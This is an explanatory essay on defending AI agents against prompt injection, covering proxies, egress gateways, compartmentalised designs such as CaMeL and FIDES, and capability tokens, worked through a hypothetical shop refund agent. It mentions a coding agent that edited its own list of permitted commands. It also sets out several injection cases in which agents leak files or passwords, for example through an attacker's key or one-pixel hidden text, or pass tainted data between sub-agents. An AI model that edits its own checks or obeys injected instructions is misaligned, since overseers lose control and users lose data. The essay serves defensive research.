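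The design also checks only what an agent sends. Tran and colleagues consider incoming material much harder to check, because a malicious sender can avoid any channel the sidecar can inspect, or attach false information. Anthropic already checks some incoming material in Claude Code and Cowork, where proxies can pass a tool's output to a small classifier before the model reads it. The company concedes that this adds delay and isn't a perfect defence.

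Tran and colleagues offer a reference design, with no prototype or measurements. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) built a prototype of a related idea, an agent mesh, which can allow a call, block it, modify it or pause it for human review. They compare it to a service mesh but note that it checks the meaning of an interaction, such as whether an agent may use a tool with particular arguments, as well as how the data travels. They ran three sample applications 50 times each with a small Claude model. A script approved every request for human review, so the runs show that the prototype can intercept calls but are little evidence of how good its decisions are. They also caution that checks made by a model are only probabilistic.

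### Whether an agent can police itself

The proposal assumes that an agent cannot reliably enforce rules on itself, and there is good evidence for this. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an attack in which injected text makes an agent send data to an attacker's website. Without defences, the attack always succeeded. When the agent was firmly instructed to treat web content as data and never as commands, the attack still succeeded two-thirds of the time. A list of approved domains, enforced in the network, blocked every attempt, but the attacker's domain was clearly outside the policy, which is the easiest case for such a list.

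*NetInjectBench* (2026), which studied agents that manage computer networks, found that safety prompts and a second model acting as judge reduced unsafe tool calls but did not eliminate them. Stronger models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded about 5% to 6% of the time. An agent that answers email from the public lets attackers try as many times as they want.

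*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) concludes that safety has to come from the infrastructure, because a platform can enforce limits, while instructions in a prompt are only requests. It cites Kubernetes and service meshes as a precedent, since they moved the work of coordinating services out of individual applications.

This supports enforcement outside the agent, but not specifically in the network. Tran and colleagues classify sandboxes and tool-control systems such as Progent as agent-level defences, which they say are limited because they rely on the agent to make security decisions. That criticism applies to prompts and training, but not to an operating-system sandbox, where the kernel makes the decision, or to Progent's fixed checks, which run in ordinary code. Tran and colleagues also invoke the end-to-end argument, a principle about which functions belong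 at a network's endpoints, but they treat the manipulable agent as the endpoint and overlook the software around it.

### Local actions and traffic that avoids the proxy

A proxy also can't block the many consequential actions that never cross the network. For example, a coding agent can delete a folder, overwrite a customer database stored on the same computer or, as Amp did, edit its own list of permitted commands. Nor can the proxy intercept messages to a local MCP server that communicates through standard input and output, although it can still control any outside connections that server makes.

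*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between attacks on web applications that use language models. If an attacker persuades an agent to contact an internal address, such as the service that gives cloud programs their temporary credentials, denying outgoing connections by default blocks the request. When the attack stays inside the application, for example by altering a database query or retrieving another customer's record, the application has to do most of the checking.

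Tran and colleagues propose that their sidecar intercept access to files and the agent's memory as well as network traffic. That would cover more harmful actions, but a network proxy doesn't receive writes to a local disk. Something in the agent's runtime would have to stop each write and request a decision from the sidecar, so the design depends on control of the runtime for local actions.

Traffic that does leave the machine can still avoid the proxy. Istio warns that a service and its sidecar have little separation because they run in the same pod and share network settings. A compromised service may be able to remove the rules that redirect its traffic, or replace the sidecar. Istio guarantees only that a service cannot bypass another pod's sidecar. In the shop, the refund server's sidecar can therefore reliably check calls from the agent, but the agent's shell may be able to bypass the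 agent's sidecar and contact the payment company directly.

Researchers from the security firm Wiz got past Istio in a cloud provider's workflow service, which let customers run their own code, and gained access to the network. *Best Practices for Secure Istio Deployment with Gloo Mesh Core* attributes this partly to the mistaken assumption that a sidecar acts as a firewall for outgoing traffic. The guide comes from a company that sells a version of Istio, so it has an interest in clearing the software of blame, but Istio's own documentation also warns against this assumption.

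Istio's redirection also handles only TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Computers usually look up internet addresses over another protocol, UDP, so a sidecar limited to TCP would probably have missed the leak described earlier, in which Claude Code put secrets into an address and ran `ping`.

Istio's newer ambient mode runs the basic proxy on each machine instead of inside the pod, so a compromised service cannot control it. Even so, Istio doesn't guarantee that all outgoing traffic reaches a proxy. It recommends an egress gateway, a shared proxy for traffic leaving the mesh, together with a network policy that blocks every other way out. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* explains that such a gateway can limit connections by source identity and destination domain.

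Companies often leave out network policies. Kubernetes lets all pods communicate with each other by default, and *Enabling Network Policy Enforcement in Service Meshes* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) cites studies finding that only 9% of Kubernetes clusters use any network policies. That figure covers clusters in general, and those that run agents may differ. Some of the add-ons that should enforce these policies ignore them, and developers have to coordinate with infrastructure teams to write them correctly. A company that adds agents to an existing mesh should therefore check for network policies before relying on the mesh to confine the agents.

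### When a permitted request is the wrong one

The third premise, that the network can tell a proper request from an improper one, is the weakest for controls that check only the destination. For example, someone outside Anthropic reported that a malicious file in a folder the user had shared with Claude Cowork could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's key. Cowork's proxy allowed the leak to the attacker's account because the files were going to Anthropic's own domain, which Cowork needs in order to work.

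The virtual machine worked as intended, and nothing about the destination was suspicious. According to Anthropic, the log in a case like this just shows a successful, authorised request, so a reviewer would have no reason to investigate.

Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts requests to Anthropic's services and passes only those with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because, at its servers, a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request. However, an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the check.

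Anthropic now considers each entry on its list of approved domains a grant of every function that anyone can reach through that domain. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but approving its own domain had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, including attackers' accounts. Many ordinary services present the same problem. A developer who approves a code-hosting site so that an agent can download software may also be letting the agent publish files there.

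The shop's leak to an approved domain follows the same pattern, and a similar fix would help. A proxy that can decrypt traffic to the file-sharing service could require every request to use the shop's own account. Injected text might still cause the agent to upload the addresses to that account and share the folder with a stranger, so the proxy would also have to restrict sharing. It might be easier to remove the domain from the approved list and give the agent a tool that only downloads suppliers' reports.

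A network check can therefore recognise some improper requests if it can read them and has the right facts. An egress filter that reads only domain names meets neither condition. A gateway that reads MCP arguments can compare a refund's account with the shop's records, but it must get those records from the shop, because an account number supplied by a deceived agent can't be trusted. The context-aware check that Tran and colleagues propose would also need a trustworthy source for facts such as the user's intent. The harmful skill is harder to stop, because each of its refunds looks valid. The shop would need a rule that an employee must examine a complaint before anyone pays the refund, and a record of those examinations that the proxy can check.

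### AgentROA's signed permissions

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* proposes a check that could work the same way at several points in the network. It borrows from internet routing, in which networks announce the addresses they can reach, and a signed record lets other networks verify that an announcement comes from the rightful network. In AgentROA, a company signs an "envelope" at the start of each session that lists what an agent may do. A separate process called a Border Gateway then handles each request:

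1. It verifies the envelope's signature and expiry date, and confirms that the company's policy hasn't changed since it issued the envelope.
2. It checks that the requested action is on the list.
3. If one agent has delegated the task to another, it checks that the second agent's permissions are no broader than the first's.
4. It signs and stores a receipt of its decision, then forwards or refuses the request.

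The gateway stores the receipt before it forwards the request, so a record exists even if the action later fails. An auditor can use the receipt to verify what the gateway decided without relying on the agent's account.

The draft describes four places for the gateway. A gateway in front of MCP servers is easy to install, but it misses shell commands and direct connections, which the draft lists as a threat. A gateway inside a service mesh covers calls between services in any protocol, but not actions within a single process. One placed where traffic leaves the agent's environment covers all outgoing calls. A gateway can also sit in front of one sensitive system, such as payments, which then refuses any agent request that lacks a receipt.

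The fourth option would help the shop with the shell detour, because a direct request from the shell would have no receipt. But the payment system would have to require one, and the shop may not control that system. Covering all outgoing traffic is also difficult in practice, because agents must present an envelope with each request and an ordinary shell command doesn't. The gateway would have to reject such requests unless someone adapted the programs that make them.

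AgentROA would not stop the unverified refund. Its envelope lists actions such as calling `issue_refund`, but its published procedure doesn't compare a call's arguments with permitted values. The receipt contains a digital fingerprint of the arguments, which could later help prove which account the agent had paid. An envelope can also set a budget, but the procedure only checks that a sub-agent's budget is no larger than its parent's. It doesn't compare a refund's amount with the budget.

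*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* has no official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Joseph Michalak of the company Nivalto submitted it as an individual. No part of the IETF adopted it, and it expired in October 2026. Nivalto (2026) has disclosed a pending patent application related to the draft and has not committed to any licensing terms, so a company that implemented AgentROA could later have to pay for a licence or stop using it.

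## Splitting an agent into compartments

A gateway can read the account number in a refund call, but it cannot determine whether the agent got that number from the shop's records or from a stranger's email. The same model inside the agent processed both sources. Compartmentalisation divides a system so that no single part holds a dangerous combination of data and powers. Unlike a sandbox, which puts one boundary around the whole agent, it puts boundaries between the agent's parts.

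### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination that lets attackers steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Prompt injection can then make the agent read the private data and send it out. When researchers demonstrated such attacks on commercial products, the vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data took out. Users who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them, and a tool can leak data in many ways, such as making a web request, loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

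One tool may supply more than one part of the combination. An email tool gives access to private messages and lets any stranger send text to the agent. GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three parts because it could read issues written by strangers, access private projects and publish changes.

Model Context Protocol cites an attack that combined different tools. A malicious calendar event contained an instruction, a calendar server delivered it to the model, and a separate tool for running code could carry it out. The maintainers conclude that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". A client therefore cannot judge how dangerous an email search tool is from its annotation, since that depends on what else the agent can use.

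A client could instead mark the session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, then require approval for any action that could send data out. But the shop's agent starts almost every job by reading a customer's email, so staff would have to approve nearly every reply. Compartments can avoid this by confining the taint to one part of the agent.

The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't cover the unverified refund, where a stranger's email and the power to pay are enough to cause the loss. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) mentions a broader rule that browser developers use, the Rule of 2, under which a component should never combine untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. If a language model counts as unsafe, the rule implies that a model reading strangers' emails should not also control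 refunds.

### A separate model for each application

Web browsers once ran many sites together, and developers later separated them so that one site could not interfere with another. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, apply this idea to agents. Their system gives each application, such as email or cloud storage, its own model and memory in a separate process called a spoke. A central hub handles the user's requests and all messages between spokes. Suppose a user asks the system to email a file from a cloud drive:

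1. The hub plans which applications the request needs.
2. It starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and any necessary data.
3. The email spoke asks the hub for help with fetching a file. The hub replies with a fixed format for the request.
4. The hub asks the user before passing the request to the cloud drive spoke, and again before returning the answer. If the exchange wasn't in the hub's plan, the permission dialog includes a warning.

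Ordinary code passes the messages between compartments, so an injected instruction cannot make it skip a step. In one demonstration, a fake ride-hailing application contained an instruction to add $10 to a rival's fares. A system that ran both applications in one session followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the instruction never reached the part that handled the rival's fares. The separation also prevents accidental leaks. In another test, the single-session system gave a flight-booking application details of the user's heart surgery, which the user had entered for a medical appointment.

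Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and a similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. IsolateGPT displayed a permission dialog in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning, so those attacks could succeed only if the user gave permission. No real users took part, so the test didn't measure how often people would give it.

On ordinary requests, the two systems were about equally accurate. IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than the other system on three-quarters of requests, but on the two requests that involved ten or more applications, it averaged 127 seconds, compared with 58 for the other system. In a sample of requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

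IsolateGPT does not address attacks within a single application. A malicious email can take over the email spoke, which can read and send messages, although the spoke still needs the user's consent for irreversible actions such as sending. When Kim and colleagues built their own version of IsolateGPT and tested it on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 72% of tasks, compared with 81% for an agent with no protection. Their test was harsh because it included attacks that only supply false information, which separating applications does little to stop.

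Splitting the shop's agent this way separates email from refunds, but the stranger's account number still has to pass from one to the other. It would travel in a correctly formatted request, and the hub has no way to detect that the account number is wrong.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent with permissions

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent by trust. One model can use tools but never reads untrusted content, which is left to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. Several later designs build on it.

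Prompt Flow Integrity, a system by Kim and colleagues, has a trusted agent with the user's permissions and an untrusted agent that has none by default. When a tool returns untrusted text, ordinary code stores it and gives the trusted agent only a reference, such as `#DATA1`. The trusted agent can put the reference into a later tool call, and the code then substitutes the real text. If the trusted agent needs a particular fact, such as a date on a web page, it has the untrusted agent extract it and receives the answer as another reference.

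An injected instruction therefore cannot reach the agent that could carry it out, but false or harmful data can still reach a tool. If a user wants a news summary emailed to Alice, the summary might contain a link to a fraudulent site. The system alerts the user each time before untrusted data enters an action that the untrusted agent could not perform itself. In the shop, a refund to an account taken from an email would trigger an alert showing the account number and its source.

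The unprotected agent completed 81% of AgentDojo tasks, but only 12% while also withstanding the attacks. Prompt Flow Integrity raised that share to 62%. Most of the failures Kim and colleagues examined happened because the models used references incorrectly or asked the untrusted agent poor questions. The system took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost.

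Kim and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded, but they counted an attack as stopped if the user received an alert. That is generous, given the risk of approval fatigue. The system raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 if it had asked before every tool call. They also report no false alarms, but they define an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged action, even if the data is harmless, such as an honest news summary.

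### The refund request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has the trusted model write a complete program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that this model, the planner, works from the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these records "capabilities", but unlike capability tokens, they are labels on data and grant no authority.

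Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to refund the customer who sent the latest complaint. The planner might write:

```python
email = get_latest_email("complaints")

claim = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract the order number and account from: {email}",
    RefundClaim
)

order = get_order(claim.order_number)

issue_refund(
    order=order.number,
    amount_cents=order.price_cents,
    account=claim.account
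)
```

The refund then proceeds as follows:

1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from an outside sender. The planner never reads it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in an order number and an account. If the email also contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the worst that this model can do is fill in those two fields wrongly.
3. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the email. It then looks up the order in the shop's records.
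4. Before issuing the refund, the interpreter applies the shop's policy to the arguments. The policy requires an account from the shop's own records. This account came from the email, so the interpreter refuses the call and the refund tool never runs.

Without that policy, CaMeL would pay the stranger. The attacker would have changed only a value inside the program, not the program itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such agents, that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that still counts as trusted. But someone has to specify which values must be trusted. In the paper's example, the policy checks an email's subject and body but not the recipient's address, which the quarantined model extracted from untrusted text.

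The shop could have the plan send the refund to the account on file for the order, but the order number used to look up that account would still come from the email. A policy that refused every value influenced by the email would therefore block all refunds of this kind. A policy that checked only which tool supplied the account would allow genuine refunds, but a stranger could still trigger an undeserved refund to another customer by giving that customer's order number.

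CaMeL also prevents some harmless tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it without any attacks on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it completed 49. In 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and most of the remaining tasks violated CaMeL's policies.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the loss with five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents cooperate on professional tasks. Even without data policies, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool's description.

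CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a model of all the paths the program could take, and uses a conventional program called a model checker to look for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner can use that path to repair the plan. The shop could write this rule:

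AG(call_issue_refund ⇒ complaint_examined)

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule rejects any plan that could issue a refund before an employee examines the complaint, so it could stop a plan based on the harmful skill before the shop lost any money. But it only ensures that the review step comes first. The step itself has to stop the program if the employee rejects the complaint.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team and, for each, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They designed the rules to be hard to express naturally in CaMeL, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds, not how often real plans break such rules. CaMeLoT also cannot replace the checks CaMeL makes during a run. Of the 28 CaMeL policies they tried to reproduce, six depended at least partly on facts available only during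 a run, such as who has access to a shared file.

### Information-flow labels in FIDES

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an agent that chooses one tool call at a time, so it can respond to results as they arrive. The paper's system, FIDES, uses an integrity label to record whether data is trustworthy and a confidentiality label to record who may read it.

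When FIDES combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

In FIDES, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is labeled untrusted. The conversation also has a label, based on everything the planner model has read. One policy permits consequential tool calls only if the conversation that produced them was trusted. Another lets the agent send data only to people allowed to read it.

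Under these rules, a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with references, much as Prompt Flow Integrity does, but it doesn't hide parts of a result that wouldn't make the conversation's label stricter.

The confidentiality label can stop the shop's leak even though the shop has approved the file-sharing service's domain. If only shop staff may read customers' addresses, FIDES can refuse to upload them to a stranger's account there. This depends on accurate information about who can read files in that account. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be wrong. For example, they treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, but someone may have forwarded it.

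They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks switched on, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues had excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. The checks thus provided the security, and hiding untrusted text mainly helped the agent to keep working under them. The percentages of ordinary tasks completed were:

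| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policies let many travel tools run even in untrusted conversations. The checks therefore blocked little, while GPT-4o had trouble using the references. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues note that each question to the quarantined model adds time and tokens, but they did not measure how much.

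FIDES also doesn't stop an observer from inferring private information from the agent's choice of actions, because it only controls where the agent copies data. If the shop's agent contacts a supplier only when a customer reports a dangerous fault, anyone who sees the contact can infer that a customer reported one. Preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost all public actions after the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

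### When the plan depends on untrusted text

In the refund example, the employee's request determines the steps and the email only fills in the details. A request to complete today's items on a to-do list is harder, because the list determines the steps. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as depending on data in this way, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that such tasks are difficult for the Dual LLM pattern because the planner cannot choose steps specified by untrusted data without reading that data, which would break the isolation.

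One way around this is to give the shop's CaMeL plan separate branches for refunds, exchanges and delivery questions, and let the email determine which one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call an attacker's influence over this choice "branch steering". They don't count it as a breach because the attacker cannot add a new action, but reaching the refund branch may be all a dishonest customer wants.

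FIDES can instead limit how much information the planner receives. If a user wants the agent to schedule any meeting requested by email, the quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no" to whether an email asks for one. The planner receives only that answer, and the quarantined model extracts the date and participants separately. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction to forward the inbox, so a policy can let it influence an action that untrusted free text could not. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how well it works. It also wouldn't help the shop decide whether a kettle really arrived broken, because a lying customer could still make that one answer false.

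Prompt Flow Integrity leaves the decision to the user. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The trusted agent can request permission to treat the guide as instructions, and the user sees the text and its source before deciding. This makes the task possible, but the user has to recognise a fake guide that installs malware. Kim and colleagues concede that users may lack the knowledge to judge such requests, or may approve them without thinking.

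The remaining choice is to refuse the task. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were deliberate refusals of tasks in which the user wanted the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

Shell commands create a further problem because CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with clear meanings, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. A coding agent also often needs to read an error message before choosing its next command. Kim and colleagues did test their system on 19 file-management tasks with a shell, putting the untrusted agent's shell in a sandbox. The system completed 13 tasks securely. The unprotected agent completed 17, but at least one attack succeeded against it on every task. The protection more than tripled the running time and the number of tokens.

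### Trusting a sub-agent's summary

Dividing work among several agents creates compartments only if something restricts what passes between them. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Instructions hidden in one-pixel type on a web page led the main agent to collect passwords and code, then use a browser sub-agent to send them out by visiting a malicious site. The two agents had separate jobs, but together they completed the trifecta.

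Information coming back from a sub-agent can be just as dangerous. Suppose the shop's complaint-sorting agent reports, "Complaint 14 verified, refund to the new account." The main agent may trust this as the sub-agent's own finding, even though the word "verified" came from the customer's email. However little authority the sub-agent has, its summary deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text it draws on. Prompt Flow Integrity follows this rule by tagging the untrusted agent's answer with the sources of everything that agent read.

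CaMeL can lose track of which data is untrusted when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, an orchestrator had them summarised, and a notification agent sent the message. The database contained an injected instruction to email the information to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the entire request as a trusted instruction. The notification agent then sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

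Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They show that protecting each agent separately cannot rule it out if any tool returns untrusted data and agents are free to put tool results into requests to each other. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data in every such request:

```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack.",
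    variables={"summary": summary}
)
```

The notification agent's planner reads only the message. The interpreter refuses the request if the message depends on any tool's output, and it keeps the labels on data that moves between agents.

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering caused all the successes against separately protected agents. Results varied widely between models. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The attacks didn't adapt to the defences, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 needs no protection. On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with separate CaMeL agents, but only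 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

All these tests ran without data policies. Multi-CaMeL kept instructions in the summaries from taking effect, but a summary could still contain false information, such as a stranger's account number. The shop's sorting agent can use a simpler safeguard because its job needs no free text. It can run without tools and return one category from a fixed list for each complaint. An injected instruction could then make the agent choose the wrong category, but could not make it pass an account number to the agent that pays refunds.

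## Capability tokens and delegated authority

A sub-agent that only sorts complaints can work without tools, but one that pays refunds needs some of its parent agent's authority. If that authority is a login session or an account key, the parent has to hand over all of it. A capability token names one resource and carries the right to use it, so the parent can pass on the right to refund one order and keep the rest.

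### Names and permissions in one object

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" for such grants in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. They were designing an operating system for computers that ran several programs at once. Each computation had a list of the objects it could use and what it could do with each, and it could not access anything else.

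Most operating systems use access lists instead. An access list belongs to a resource and names the accounts that may use it. A program asks for a file by name, and the system checks whether the program's account is on the file's list. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens for the right people. The program's authority is called ambient because the program never chooses which of its rights to use.

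Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file because a user supplied the file's name and the compiler had the authority to write to it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has a token for the statistics file and the user supplies another for the debugging output. Each token "both identifies the file and authorizes the compiler to write there". A user who has no token for the billing file cannot pass one on, and the compiler doesn't need to check any names.

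The shop could fix the unverified refund in the same way. Its refund tool accepts any text formatted as an account number. Instead, the order system could issue each order a token that can only be used to pay the account on file for that order, and the refund tool could accept only these tokens. A stranger's email could still contain an account number, but the agent could not turn that number into a token. The harness should store the tokens and show the model only short references to them, because an injected instruction can make a model reveal any text it has read.

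Tokens also suit agents that start other agents. Access lists work best when the names on them rarely change, so in practice they name user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that gave each running program its own permissions, but all the capability systems they examined did. In a capability system, a new sub-agent starts with only the tokens its parent gives it. The shop's complaint-sorting agent would have no refund token unless another agent deliberately passed it one.

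### Confused deputies that remain

A token stops an attacker from choosing a resource they have no right to use, but not from influencing what a program does with its own tokens. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that this gap exists even in a very simple programming language.

By one definition, a program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location worth protecting, the attacker either cannot affect the final value or could have written that value there directly. In one counterexample, a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place the attacker cannot. A web server that passes malicious text to a database makes the same mistake. In another, the attacker controls only a yes-or-no value that decides which of two numbers the program writes. The program uses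 its own token properly each time, but the attacker still affects the result.

The shop's agent is in the same position when a lying customer persuades it to use a valid refund token.

Rajani and colleagues found that tokens prevent every attack of this kind only if trusted code never holds a token for anything the attacker wants to change. Almost no useful program meets that condition. In their model, tracking where each value came from prevented all the attacks without that condition. The tracking included values that only influenced which branch the program took. CaMeL's labels on values address the same part of the problem, so an operator may want both tokens and labels.

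### Passing on less authority

Attenuation means passing on a grant in a narrower form, never a wider one. If A(G) is the set of actions that grant G permits, a child grant G′ attenuates G when A(G′) ⊆ A(G). Progent applies the same test to successive policies for one agent, but here it compares the grants of two agents. Software usually checks each dimension of the grant separately:

```text
operations(G′) ⊆ operations(G)
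resources(G′)  ⊆ resources(G)
ceiling(G′)    ≤ ceiling(G)
expiry(G′)     ≤ expiry(G)
depth(G′)      < depth(G)
```

Depth is the number of further handovers allowed. It must fall with each handover, so every chain ends. The other conditions carry over from one handover to the next, so the last agent in a chain of any length can never exceed the authority first granted.

Suppose the shop's manager authorises the main agent to pay refunds. It delegates kitchen goods to a second agent, which starts a worker to deal with one broken kettle:

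| Holder | Orders covered | Ceiling per refund | Expires | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | All | $500 | 18:00 | 2 |
| Kitchen agent | Kitchen goods | $100 | 12:00 | 1 |
| Refund worker | K-1042 | $40 | 10:15 | 0 |

At 10:05 the worker requests a $35 refund for order K-1042, and the refund server allows it. The server would refuse a request for $60, although either of the other agents could have refunded that much, and it would refuse any request after 10:15. The worker cannot start a helper with refund powers because it has no handovers left. The kitchen agent cannot give a worker a ceiling of $200.

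The comparison covers one child at a time, so the kitchen agent could start 20 workers with a $40 ceiling each, and every grant would be valid. To limit its total losses, the shop needs a counter that all the workers share. Attenuation protects the shop from the worker but not from the main agent, which keeps its $500 grant. The agent with the broadest grant should therefore read as little text from strangers as possible.

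### How macaroons reveal a missing restriction

An attacker who controlled the worker would have reason to delete the $40 limit from its token, because that would restore the kitchen agent's $100 limit. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token design that prevents such deletions. Any holder can narrow the token by adding restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

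The design relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. For the refund ceilings, the chain would be:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  token_id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 500")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 100")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 40")
```

Only the refund server knows K. Each code becomes the key for the next line, and the token contains the identifier, the list of caveats and the latest code. The kitchen agent has s2, so it can add the $40 caveat, calculate s3 and give the worker a token ending in s3. Expiry times and order numbers would be further caveats in the same chain.

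To remove the $40 caveat, the worker would need s2, which it never received and cannot derive from s3. If it deletes the caveat anyway, the server recalculates the chain from K, gets s2 instead of s3, and rejects the token. Changing "40" to "90" fails for the same reason. Adding a looser caveat at the end has no effect, because the server requires every caveat to hold.

A caveat can also require proof from another service, and this could help with the harmful skill. The refund server could issue tokens that work only if the complaints desk confirms that an employee has examined the complaint. This caveat contains a new secret key in two encrypted copies, one for the desk and one for the refund server:

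1. The agent sends the desk its copy.
2. The desk checks its records. If an employee has examined the complaint, it uses the key to sign a proof that might last a few minutes.
3. The agent sends the proof to the refund server along with its token.
4. The refund server decrypts its own copy of the key and verifies the proof.

The skill could still direct the agent to refund every open complaint, but the agent would get no proof for complaints nobody had examined. The two services don't have to communicate directly.

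Macaroons have two main weaknesses. Only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because verification requires the secret key K, and anyone with K could rewrite the caveats. Also, anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, unless a caveat restricts it to, say, one network address.

### Binding a token to one agent

A stolen token is less useful if it works only for the program that received it. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker on this principle in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026). It is a program between agents and tools that issues every token and checks every call. When one agent delegates to another, the broker creates a short-lived token with narrower permissions and ties it to the second agent's cryptographic identity. Revoking a token also disables all the tokens derived from it.

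The broker is about 160 lines of Python. It resisted 11 attacks on its design, including attempts to strip caveats, use an expired token and delegate a token that the agent didn't hold. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, as any correct use of HMAC should.

Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 cases of a compromised sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Both figures follow from the simulation's settings, since 8,100 is the size of the environment and 1.5 is the average size of a delegated task. More generally, with the broker, adding tools to the environment doesn't increase what a compromised sub-agent can reach.

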